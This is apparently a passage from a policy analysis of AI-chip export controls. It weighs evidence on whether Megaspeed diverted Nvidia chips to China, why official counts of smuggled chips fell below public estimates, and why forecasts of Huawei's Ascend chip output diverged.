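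Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found there. The word "substantially" leaves room for many missing chips. If Nvidia identified 95% of the 136,000, 6,800 would be missing, and if it identified 99%, about 1,400 would be.

Huang went further and said Nvidia had "counted every one", but Teter testified that Nvidia's team had not physically verified every chip and could not rule out small-scale diversion, or diversion after its visits. Nvidia may have used paperwork to account for some of the chips, which would explain why the two men described the same audit differently.

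Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. The servers might have moved after the visit, or the operators might have known the customer by another name. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, it is also a good reason to doubt the audit's result at those two sites.

Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. It also says it cooperated with US inspections (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). That claim is compatible with Teter's account, because the company could have admitted BIS agents in June and turned Nvidia away in October.

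The Gigabyte rack that reporters traced to Shanghai settles very little. Reports link the site to Megaspeed, and Gigabyte calls the rack a licensed sample, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Nobody has confirmed how the rack reached China or whether it was one of the machines Megaspeed imported. Even if it was, its 72 main Nvidia processors would account for only about 0.1% of the missing chips.

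### What would settle the difference

Investigators could settle most of the dispute by comparing two lists of serial numbers. The first would cover every chip that Nvidia and its customers sold to Megaspeed, directly or through middlemen. Inspectors would compile the second by opening Megaspeed's servers and reading the numbers on the chips. They would need to visit all the sites at about the same time, or Megaspeed could move servers between sites and have them counted twice.

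McGuire similarly wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish exactly how many chips went to which data centres.

Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The census could be valuable if the firm gives the serial numbers to BIS and lets officials check a sample of the chips. A total without serial numbers would be much weaker evidence, since Megaspeed is paying for the work and could face prosecution if chips are missing.

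Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia tool that can estimate where a chip is running, may help track future sales. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from Shanghai. But the tool cannot locate a chip that is not running, such as one in a crate, and a smuggler would presumably keep the software from reporting.

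Even a perfect count in 2026 would not establish where every chip was in 2025. A chip in Malaysia today could have spent months elsewhere, though moving it back would be expensive and risky. If a chip were missing from a warehouse, investigators would still need shipping papers, messages or a witness to learn where it went.

Chinese companies may also be using chips whose location is known. Megaspeed rented computing power to Alibaba and others. If it rented out all 136,000 chips, they would add to the compute available to China whether they were in Johor or Shanghai. Finding the missing 50,000 outside China would therefore move them from the smuggled total to the rented one without necessarily reducing the overall figure. Their location matters much more to whether anyone broke the law.

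### What US intelligence is said to believe

The claims about Chinese intelligence in this case are allegations. Newspapers reported them, mostly citing anonymous officials, and the agencies have not published the evidence.

The broadest claim is that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, has run a campaign for at least two years to get advanced chips. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that a working group under the minister, Chen Yixin, was helping Chinese companies acquire and smuggle them. The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026) says the Times cited current and former security and intelligence officials from Asia, the United States and Europe. Support from several governments makes the claim more credible than if it came from Washington alone, although those governments may have shared the same intelligence.

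If the claim is true, smuggling may be larger and harder to detect than the known cases suggest. An intelligence service can supply false identities, money and warnings that an ordinary dealer cannot. But the claim gives no number of chips for the reported campaign, so analysts cannot add any to their totals.

The claims about Alice Huang are more specific and less settled. *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO* (Moon, 2026) relayed reports that the ministry had recruited her. Ten days later, two people familiar with the matter gave Reuters a more cautious account, published in The Straits Times as *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They said US agencies were still trying to determine her relationship with the ministry. The evidence so far suggested that she was probably an "asset", someone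 who shared information, rather than a fully trained spy.

Reuters could not verify the allegations of spying or reach her for comment. The Chinese government has called them "pure fabrication". On 8 December the New York Times reported that several other current and former Megaspeed executives had been in contact with the ministry. According to Shalev (2026), in *US Intelligence Finds More Spy Contacts at Nvidia's Buyer*, officials suspect some of them of being assets too, but the report named none of them.

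Neither contact with an intelligence service nor Megaspeed's funding shows where any chips went. A confidential analysis by Strider Technologies, a private intelligence firm, and a New York Times review of company filings traced about $3.6 billion of Chinese government funding through firms associated with Alice Huang's family or business contacts. Some of the money paid for data centres that received Nvidia chips, but the Times said the research did not establish that China's military had used the chips.

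Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations in server purchases. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Investigations of the company and six other people continue. The finding on false declarations does not clear Megaspeed of smuggling, because it concerned one person and a particular offence under Singapore law.

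The warning does bear on what Nvidia told the US government. Stanciuc reported that Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that she was "not as important" in Megaspeed as she made out. Singapore's government says she had been chief executive, chairwoman and one of the people who controlled the company. Nvidia may have believed what it said, but an official who relied on it would have underestimated her role.

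Information may also have failed to reach Nvidia. Jensen Huang knew Alice Huang personally. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said the government never gave him a defensive briefing about her, the kind officials give to warn people whom a foreign intelligence service may be targeting. He also said he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information. It is not publicly known when US agencies first suspected her, so they may have had nothing to warn him about while he was dealing with her.

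### What the December hearings established

House committee leaders questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors on 1 December and Teter on 2 December. The Senate Banking Committee then held a public hearing with Huang on 3 December. The three sessions produced information about what Nvidia had checked, but no count of diverted chips.

Huang's position changed most clearly on smuggling in general. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted to China. He later told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Both sides of the policy debate therefore accept that smuggling happens, but they disagree about how much.

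On Megaspeed he conceded much less. He wrote in his statement that he did not believe the company was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. Both claims are about what Nvidia believed, so they could be truthful even if Megaspeed had sent all 50,000 missing chips to China.

Senators repeatedly pressed Huang on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire, who favours tighter controls, describes Huang's answers as evasive and regards this number as the most important thing the hearings could have revealed. Nvidia should at least know how many chips it sold to Megaspeed directly, so it is hard to see why Huang could not have given that number.

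Teter, the lawyer who oversaw export compliance, admitted under oath that Nvidia had not physically checked every chip in its audit. Given his role and the oath, this is the best public evidence that the question remains open. He also said that inspections had shown Megaspeed to be a real cloud business. That makes it unlikely that the whole company was a front for smuggling, but it could still have diverted some of its chips.

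Congress was asking the wrong people for a total. Nvidia knows what it sold, while BIS has the inspection report, records from other companies and whatever intelligence the agencies have shared. House Democrats did ask Commerce for documents by 1 December, but to find out whether Nvidia had influenced the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026).

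The government may have a good estimate that it cannot release during a criminal investigation. But Commerce and Justice had already broken their usual silence in November with a statement defending their handling of the case. They said when agents had inspected Megaspeed and whom they had interviewed, but not how many chips the agents had seen or how many were missing. Even a partial count would have been far more useful to outside analysts than the statement's general figures on prosecutions and penalties.

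It is also possible that nobody in government has made a full count. The June 2025 inspection took place with Singapore police, presumably in Singapore, but the site where Nvidia's staff were later turned away was in Malaysia. When the government wanted a fuller inventory, it asked Nvidia to do the work. Nvidia has the technical knowledge and the serial numbers, but it has an interest in finding as many chips as possible, because a large shortfall could lead to tighter limits on its sales.

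Commerce deserves credit for spotting a suspicious buyer before the press did. It was much less successful at limiting what the company could buy, and there is no public sign that starting early gave it a reliable count. Lutnick, whose department opened the case, is due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, and the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not.

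## Why have official counts of smuggled chips been lower than public estimates?

The best-known official figure for smuggled Nvidia chips in China is about 25,000. Two unnamed former officials gave it to Bloomberg for an investigation published in July 2025. Public estimates for roughly the same period are five to seven times higher. The officials were probably counting cases they knew about, while outside analysts also allowed for undetected smuggling. Later evidence favours the higher numbers, strongly for 2025 and more weakly for 2024.

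### Data centres in the desert

Bloomberg's reporters worked from Chinese investment approvals, tenders and company filings. In the last quarter of 2024, local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China, approved 39 data centres that would use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. All the companies said they wanted H100s or H200s, which they could not lawfully buy without US licences, and the US had issued none.

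Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that about 70% of the computing power was to go into a single state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. The energy company Nyocor planned a smaller project with 625 servers and about 5,000 H100s. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that by June 2025 at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won contracts to supply AI computing.

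Bloomberg found no proof that the chips had arrived, or that Chinese companies could get so many. The companies did not explain in their filings how they would buy them. Reporters asked eight operators in Yiwu for interviews, and all of them ignored the request, refused or cancelled. Some companies may also have exaggerated their plans to qualify for local incentives, which included a 20% discount on electricity.

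In Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*, the people familiar with US investigations all said they had not known about the Xinjiang projects. They said they believed there were banned chips in China, but knew of no smuggling network that could send more than 100,000 to one place.

Two former senior Biden administration officials gave the figure of 25,000. One said that number was only enough for a single medium-sized data centre and was no cause for concern. Bloomberg asked BIS how many banned chips the Trump administration believed were in China, and got no answer.

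The figure of 25,000 is not the US government's estimate. In a podcast about the investigation, Bloomberg's *China's Got Big Plans for AI* (2025), the host said that the government had no official consensus and that most of the people the reporters spoke to knew of no agreed figure. Some later coverage left this out. RCR Wireless, for example, attributed the number simply to "U.S. officials".

### Comparing like with like

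Epoch's estimate of about 660,000 H100e appears to be about 27 times the officials' figure, but the two use different units and dates. The officials counted chips, and they presumably lost access to government information when the Biden administration ended in January 2025. Their figure is therefore best compared with estimates of the number of chips smuggled by the end of 2024.

| Public estimate | Median | Multiple of 25,000 |
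| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch, H100e through 2025 | 663,000 | 27 |
| Epoch, chips through 2025 | 466,000 | 19 |
| Epoch, chips in 2024 | 169,000 | 7 |
| CNAS, chips in 2024 | 136,000 | 5 |

The officials were describing all the restricted chips in China, while the 2024 estimates leave out chips smuggled earlier. Including earlier years would widen the gap, though probably not by much, because analysts at CNAS thought smuggling was fairly small before 2024. The officials must have left out A100s and H800s that Chinese companies bought before BIS restricted them, since there were far more than 25,000 of those.

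The remaining gap is large, but the estimates are very uncertain. The officials' figure of 25,000 chips falls just inside the 90% interval from CNAS, which runs from 17,000 to 772,000. It is below Epoch's interval for 2024, which starts at 66,000.

If the officials' figure was current as of July 2025, the gap is wider. Adding half of Epoch's 2025 estimate to its 2024 estimate gives about 310,000 chips, 12 times the officials' figure.

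### Known cases and unknown ones

Published accounts do not explain how the officials reached 25,000. The officials may simply have added up known cases. As a rough check, the chips in Epoch's list of allegations add up to about 29,000, excluding Supermicro and Megaspeed, neither of which was a public smuggling case in January 2025.

The match with 25,000 shows that someone could have reached roughly that figure by counting known cases, with no allowance for undetected smuggling. The match could still be a coincidence. Some of the smaller cases also became public after January 2025, and officials may have known about others that never became public.

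If the officials counted only known cases, their figure is largely consistent with the outside estimates. At Epoch's median detection rate of 25%, 25,000 known chips would imply a true total of 100,000. A rate of 18% would give the CNAS median, and 15% would give Epoch's figure for 2024. Epoch considered both rates plausible. The officials' mistake would then have been to describe the known cases as the number of chips in China and to be reassured by that number.

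### Old information

Smuggling was growing quickly, so a figure even a few months old could be much too low. Epoch AI assigns about a third of the chips smuggled in 2024 to the last three months of the year. If the officials' information stopped in September, the comparable Epoch AI figure falls from 169,000 chips to about 114,000, which is about four and a half times the official figure instead of nearly seven times.

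Outside analysts also underestimated the growth in smuggling. The CNAS analysts' 2023 forecast for 2024 was less than a tenth of their later estimate. An official who relied on a 2023 assessment would have missed the same growth.

The officials' count of 25,000 chips was certainly out of date by the time Bloomberg published it. Epoch estimates that the $1 billion of smuggling the Financial Times reported for April to July 2025 amounted to about 24,000 chips, nearly as many as the officials had counted in total.

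### Nobody in charge of the total

No agency appears to have had the job of producing a national total. US investigators usually begin with a suspicious sale and follow the goods, while Bloomberg's reporters began with documents from the Chinese companies that wanted the chips. An official assigned to estimate China's stock would have had good reason to read those documents too. Intelligence analysts may have read them without telling the investigators.

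This explains the lack of an agreed number better than it explains why the officials' number was low. But people without an estimate of undetected smuggling tend to rely on the cases they have on file, and BIS had fewer of those than it might have had with more staff.

Departments also disagreed about how to act on the information they had. Catalini and Rugaber (2026) report in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* that the Treasury, State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on an export control list for months. Commerce had the final say. The account comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was blaming a colleague, and it concerns one company, but it suggests that the departments would have found it hard to produce a shared assessment of the whole market.

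### Did officials want a low number?

The two former officials had served in the administration that introduced the controls, and a low figure made the controls look effective. This is a reason for caution, but there is no direct evidence that their background influenced the figure.

Other officials had an incentive to emphasize smuggling rather than play it down. BIS was asking Congress for a much larger budget in 2025, and a serious smuggling problem would have strengthened its case. Kessler, the head of BIS, told lawmakers that year that smuggling was happening. In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of restricted H100s.

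It is more plausible that officials stayed silent in late 2026 to avoid embarrassment. By then senators were asking why a company under investigation had been able to keep buying chips, and any large count of smuggled chips from the Commerce Department would have made that question harder to answer.

### Whether the outside models guess too high

The CNAS estimate for 2024 is higher than the officials' figure only because its analysts assumed that some dealers made very large sales. If they had used the average sales per dealer in news reports, they would have estimated fewer than 25,000 chips.

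The assumption has held up fairly well. By Epoch's conversion, Gate of the Era's reported sales amount to nearly 10,000 chips in a few months of 2025, whereas CNAS had assumed that even a very large dealer would sell about 12,000 in a year. Epoch estimates that the alleged Supermicro scheme involved about 80,000 chips.

That alleged scheme also weakens the doubts Bloomberg's sources expressed about Xinjiang. The plans for Yiwu called for about 80,500 chips, almost exactly the number in the Supermicro case. The investigators could still have been right that nobody could gather that many in one place. The Supermicro servers allegedly went through a series of brokers, and there is no evidence that they ended up together.

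However, these examples come from 2025, and dealers may have been much smaller in 2024. The CNAS median for 2024 could be too high even though its analysts were right about where the market was heading.

### Nvidia's denials and its later admission

In 2025 Nvidia publicly put the extent of chip smuggling lower than any official did. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. When Bloomberg asked about Xinjiang, the company replied that data centres were too large and complex to smuggle easily and that it did not support or repair restricted products. It added that someone asking for chips online was a long way from building a working data centre.

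Those are decent reasons to doubt that the Yiwu project would succeed. They are weak evidence of how many chips were already in China, because a company that buys 200 chips from a dealer does not need a giant data centre or much help from Nvidia.

Huang changed his position under oath. House members questioned him for nearly 12 hours on 1 December 2026, and he largely said that he did not know or could not recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement that Nvidia's chips had been smuggled into China.

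Nvidia chief Jensen Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) that Huang also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

The supply chain could explain why Nvidia did not know the extent of smuggling, but it is a poor excuse for the flat denial in May 2025. NPR reports that Huang told senators he had learned in 2024 of a government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. The Straits Times reports that he learned in 2025 that the company might be doing so. An investigation does not prove diversion, but anyone who knew about one had good reason not to sound so certain.

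Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to justify sales to China, according to the transcript published by Hendrix. Huang's admission included no number, so it does not help in choosing between estimates of 25,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips.

### What later evidence supports

Official acknowledgements have become firmer but no more precise. On 22 November 2026, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told CNN that every country wanted Nvidia's best chips. *Клейтон допустил, что Китай получил передовые чипы Nvidia* (Mulko, 2026), a Russian state media report, says Clayton allowed that China had found ways to get them. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Intelligence Chief Acknowledges Restricted US AI Chips Reached China* (2026) quotes him as saying chips had "ended up in places they should not".

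Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief seemingly confirms China accessed restricted America-made AI chips* (2026) treats the remark more cautiously, as its title suggests. Clayton gave no number. He oversees the agencies that would hold any classified estimate, so he may have been unable to disclose a figure in a television interview.

Criminal cases are more useful because they contain quantities. The total depends heavily on how much proof one demands, as these figures for chips smuggled by the end of 2025 show:

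| What is counted | Chips |
| --- | --- |
| Chips believed to have reached China under the Hao Global plea deal | about 1,800 |
| The same, plus Supermicro servers that prosecutors explicitly place in China | about 18,000 |
| The same, but with half of all the Supermicro hardware | about 42,000 |
| Every allegation on Epoch's list | about 157,000 |
| Epoch's median, including undetected smuggling | about 466,000 |

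The Supermicro rows use Epoch's estimate that $2.5 billion of hardware contained about 80,000 chips. Prosecutors explicitly place $510 million of that hardware in China, all from April and May 2025. At the same average price, that is about 16,000 chips from one scheme in two months, or almost two thirds of the officials' figure for the whole country. The charges have not been proved in court, and a count limited to guilty pleas would still be far below 25,000 chips.

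Chinese filings have also begun to describe banned chips in use, whereas the Xinjiang documents covered only plans. Grunewald cites financing filings that describe Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. According to the filings, a drone distributor owns the servers, and its supplier was part of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, the chips reached a leading AI company through businesses that few investigators would have thought to watch.

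For the end of 2025, the evidence strongly favours the public estimates over the figure of 25,000. The Supermicro allegations, the dealers' sales and the mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian trade records all point to a much larger number. Even if investigators had already found 80% of the smuggling, Epoch's discounted cases would imply about 160,000 H100e.

The evidence for the end of 2024 is weaker because most of the best-documented shipments came later. The true number at that point was probably well above 25,000, and 100,000 is a reasonable guess. None of this evidence confirms Epoch's median of 660,000 H100e. Even if every allegation on Epoch's list were true, more than half of that total would be smuggling that nobody has identified.

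## Why did estimates of Huawei's chip output differ so widely?

US officials have both underestimated and overestimated the output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. In June 2025 the Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, about a quarter of what it shipped. Six months later, White House officials reportedly expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" of a single chip model in 2026, several times what now looks possible.

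The choice of figure for Huawei's output noticeably changes the estimate of China's compute stock. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2025 chips provided about 530,000 H100e. Huawei's best chip that year, the Ascend 910C, equals about 0.8 H100e, so 200,000 of them would have provided only 160,000 H100e. The difference is about 13% of ChinaTalk's total for China.

### The competing figures

The Commerce figure comes from public remarks and congressional testimony. In early June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China could make around 200,000 advanced chips, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025). The article suggests that this number included smartphone chips as well as AI chips, but it can't have, since Huawei alone ships tens of millions of phones.

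The following week Representative Bill Huizenga asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether this was the government's formal estimate and whether it covered all Chinese AI chips or only Huawei's. Kessler replied that Huawei would have the capacity to make "at or below 200,000" Ascend chips in 2025 (Zafar, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). He also warned against "a false sense of security" (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Accounts of the hearing do not explain how Commerce reached the number.

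The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 chips that year to customers including ByteDance. In September, the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast 805,000. Nvidia gave a higher figure in a report to the US government that The Wire China reviewed. The "few million" figure, which the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes in a letter to Lutnick, comes from a Bloomberg story that relied at least partly on an unnamed person.

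| Date | Source | Figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By June 2025 | Wall Street Journal | More than 800,000 | Deliveries of the 910B and 910C in 2025 |
| June 2025 | Commerce Department | 200,000 or fewer | Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips in 2025 |
| September 2025 | SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | Ascend chips shipped in 2025, including those with foreign parts |
| 2025 | Nvidia's report to the government | 1 million | Huawei's sales of AI chips in 2025 |
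| December 2025 | White House officials, via Bloomberg | "A few million" | Capacity to produce the 910C in 2026 |

### Capacity, sales and foreign parts

Capacity is the number of chips a company could make in a year. Sales can exceed capacity if the company has stock left from earlier years, and Huawei had a lot. It had used front companies to get processor parts from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and had stockpiled South Korean memory.

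Epoch AI suggests that Commerce may have counted only chips that China could make entirely by itself. If China's own factories could supply parts for 200,000 chips in 2025, and Huawei assembled another 600,000 from stockpiled foreign parts, Commerce's capacity figure and the Journal's delivery figure would both be correct.

If Commerce meant this, it explained itself badly. Kessler added that he expected "most or all" of the chips to go to companies in China, and one lawmaker called 200,000 "a surprisingly small number". Listeners would have concluded that Chinese companies would soon receive about 200,000 Ascends. A chip adds the same amount to China's stock whether its processor was made in Taiwan or China.

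Some estimates also left out part of the product line. Bloomberg's figure of about 300,000 chips for 2025 covered only the 910C, while Bernstein, an investment research firm, expected 350,000 of those and another 350,000 of the older 910B.

### Dies and finished chips

The main computing part of a chip is a die, a piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The 910B contains one of these dies and the 910C contains two, so a count of dies can be twice the number of chips Huawei can build.

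The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies for Huawei. Two million dies would be enough for 1 million 910Cs. CSIS allowed for losses during assembly and estimated about 750,000 finished chips, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Patel and colleagues later put the number of dies at more than 2.9 million. That would be enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs before losses, or about 1.1 million if Huawei lost a quarter of them, as CSIS had assumed.

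This stock could have covered everything Huawei shipped in both 2024 and 2025. According to SemiAnalysis's figures, Huawei shipped roughly 600,000 910Bs and 700,000 910Cs over the two years. Those chips contain about 2 million dies. Even if a quarter of the dies had been wasted, Huawei would have needed only 2.7 million.

Shipments are therefore almost no evidence of how many dies came from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire raises the possibility that SMIC made few or none of the dies in the 910B and 910C. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs in 2025 alone, though they thought Huawei would lack the memory to finish them all. Both accounts are consistent with about 800,000 shipments.

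Public reports often confuse dies with chips. Fortune (2025) correctly described the CSIS figure as 2 million dies, but Tom's Hardware called them chips in its headline, *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The House committee's letter refers to "nearly three million chips" from TSMC. A reader who took these figures as counts of finished 910Cs would overestimate Huawei's stockpile by at least a factor of two.

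### What teardowns can prove

In a teardown, engineers open a chip and identify who made its parts. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that specialises in teardowns, completed its first analyses of the 910C by August 2025 (TechInsights, 2025). In October it reported that several samples contained TSMC dies and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix (Bloomberg Government, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025).

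This is very strong evidence that Huawei used foreign parts in at least some 910Cs. It made high shipments more believable, because Huawei did not have to wait for SMIC. It also weakened forecasts of rapid growth, because the stockpile of foreign parts would run out.

A teardown is much weaker evidence of how many 910Cs have foreign parts. If half of all 910Cs contained SMIC dies, three randomly chosen samples would all have TSMC dies one time in eight. The samples were probably not random, and may have come from early production.

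Finding a TSMC die in a 2025 product does not show that TSMC was still supplying Huawei. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC said the die matched one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024 and was no newer. TSMC said it had since stopped making and selling the dies that reached Huawei.

### What the memory supply shows

Analysts can also work out how many chips Huawei could have built with the memory available to it. The 910C uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Each 910C needs eight of the 16-gigabyte stacks that China had stockpiled, for a total of 128 gigabytes.

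Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million memory stacks, including 7 million from Samsung in the month between the US announcing memory controls in December 2024 and enforcing them. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Huawei therefore had enough memory for the 800,000 chips in the higher forecasts for 2025, but this does not prove that it built them.

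Epoch AI used the same stockpile to estimate how much was left for 2026:

| Step | Stacks of HBM |
| --- | --- |
| Huawei's assumed 80% share of the stockpile | 10.4 million |
| Needed for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, with 20% lost in packaging | 7.6 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining stacks would be enough for 350,000 910Cs, or 280,000 after the same 20% loss. Epoch added 150,000 for memory it thinks smugglers brought in during 2025, for a total of 430,000. It calls the smuggling estimate highly speculative because it inferred the quantities from unusually high revenue at two companies that distribute Samsung's memory.

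Even if these inputs are far off, the memory supply is hard to reconcile with "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Two million would need 16 million stacks even if none were lost, which is more than China's stockpile held before Huawei began using it. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks that year.

But a limit on HBM applies only to chips that use it. Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 because CXMT's memory would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They considered slower types of memory but thought them unsuitable for leading AI models. Huawei then introduced the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses slower memory that CXMT makes in much larger quantities. Reuters' sources, cited by TrendForce, said Huawei aims to ship about 750,000 950PRs in 2026.

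SemiAnalysis was therefore roughly right about the supply of domestic high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but wrong about Huawei's total Ascend output. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, and that domestic HBM will support 240,000 of them.

### How a public estimate can come back as an official one

Nvidia gave the government its report while asking for permission to sell more advanced chips to China. The report warned that Huawei could gain "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". An official might reasonably have assumed that the world's largest chip company had its own information about its main Chinese rival.

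The report cited CSIS, SemiAnalysis, Bernstein, Morgan Stanley and Reuters, and contained no new modelling of Huawei's output. Nvidia's range for Huawei's 2024 sales, 200,000 to 450,000, closely matches the public estimates of 910B output for that year. The Financial Times had estimated 200,000, and SemiAnalysis and Bernstein 450,000 each.

An official who checked Nvidia's report against SemiAnalysis would have seen two sources agree, although one had partly copied the other. CSIS, a think tank, attributed its count of more than 2 million dies to government officials. If Nvidia used that count, information from one part of the government passed through CSIS and Nvidia and returned to the government as apparent confirmation.

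The "few million" figure is harder to trace. Nvidia's report projected that SMIC would have made just over 700,000 910Cs by the end of 2026. It also projected several million of the weaker 910B by 2027, so someone may have confused the two models.

SemiAnalysis is another possible source of the "few million" estimate. It calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for every die, and someone may have left out that condition. There is no public evidence for either explanation. John Moolenaar, the House committee's chairman, asked Lutnick for a briefing on the analysis behind the decision to allow H200 sales. The estimate was reportedly a factor in that decision.

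Supporters of export controls have also made mistakes when citing other people's estimates. McGuire wrote that SemiAnalysis expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. SemiAnalysis had forecast 805,000 for that year. McGuire's range resembles its forecast for 2026, so he may have attached it to the wrong year. He also described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, although both SemiAnalysis and the Wall Street Journal had already published figures that high.

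### Chip counts and computing power

McGuire's main argument holds despite the mistake because he also did the calculation for 800,000 chips. He used total processing performance, which the November 2026 rule on remote access also uses. A 910C scores about 12,500, so 800,000 of them would total about 10 billion. McGuire found that this was only about 5% of the total for all the chips Nvidia made in 2025.

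He then assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even so, its output would fall to about 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. On this measure, the disputed chip count makes a large difference to estimates of China's stock but hardly changes the comparison with the United States.

White House officials reportedly focused instead on CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend chips, and found that it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips. If Huawei can make up for weak chips by connecting more of them, comparing individual chips understates how competitive the company is.

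This argument has some merit. Many leading AI models consist of separate parts called experts, only a few of which work on any given piece of text. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips gives each chip less to store and process. Huawei also compares somewhat better on memory bandwidth. Epoch estimates that, counting only chips with Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's 2026 output will be about 1.4% of Nvidia's in memory bandwidth, compared with 0.5% in processing power.

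However, linking chips into larger systems does not increase the total number of chips. A CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips as an NVL72, and the 653,000 910Cs that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2025 would fill only about 1,700 CloudMatrix systems. The White House comparison may show that one Huawei system can compete with one Nvidia system, but it is little help in estimating China's total compute.

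Huawei also plans to link 8,192 chips in a larger system, but Epoch points out that the chips cannot all communicate at full speed at once. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how much this slows the system down.

Software may widen the gap further. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with the 80% its specifications suggest. This is evidence that figures in H100e overstate the performance of Huawei's chips.

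### Which 2025 figures held up

The best check on the forecasts is the 2025 shipment data that IDC, a market research company, published after the year ended. IDC put Huawei's shipments in China at about 812,000 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*.

| Forecast for 2025 | Chips | Compared with IDC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 1% lower |
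| Bernstein | 700,000 | 14% lower |
| Nvidia's report | 1 million | 23% higher |
| Commerce Department | 200,000 or fewer | At least 75% lower |

IDC's number is an estimate, and other firms count differently. DIGITIMES (2026), a Taiwanese technology publication, forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, up 136% from 2025. That implies they shipped about 900,000 in 2025. If Huawei had shipped IDC's 812,000 of those, its rivals would have shared about 88,000, fewer than Cambricon alone sold. DIGITIMES must either leave out some of Huawei's chips or estimate Huawei's sales to be lower than IDC does.

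The mix of models is also uncertain. A total of 812,000 chips would provide about 560,000 H100e if four fifths were 910Cs, as SemiAnalysis expected, but only about 450,000 with Bernstein's even split.

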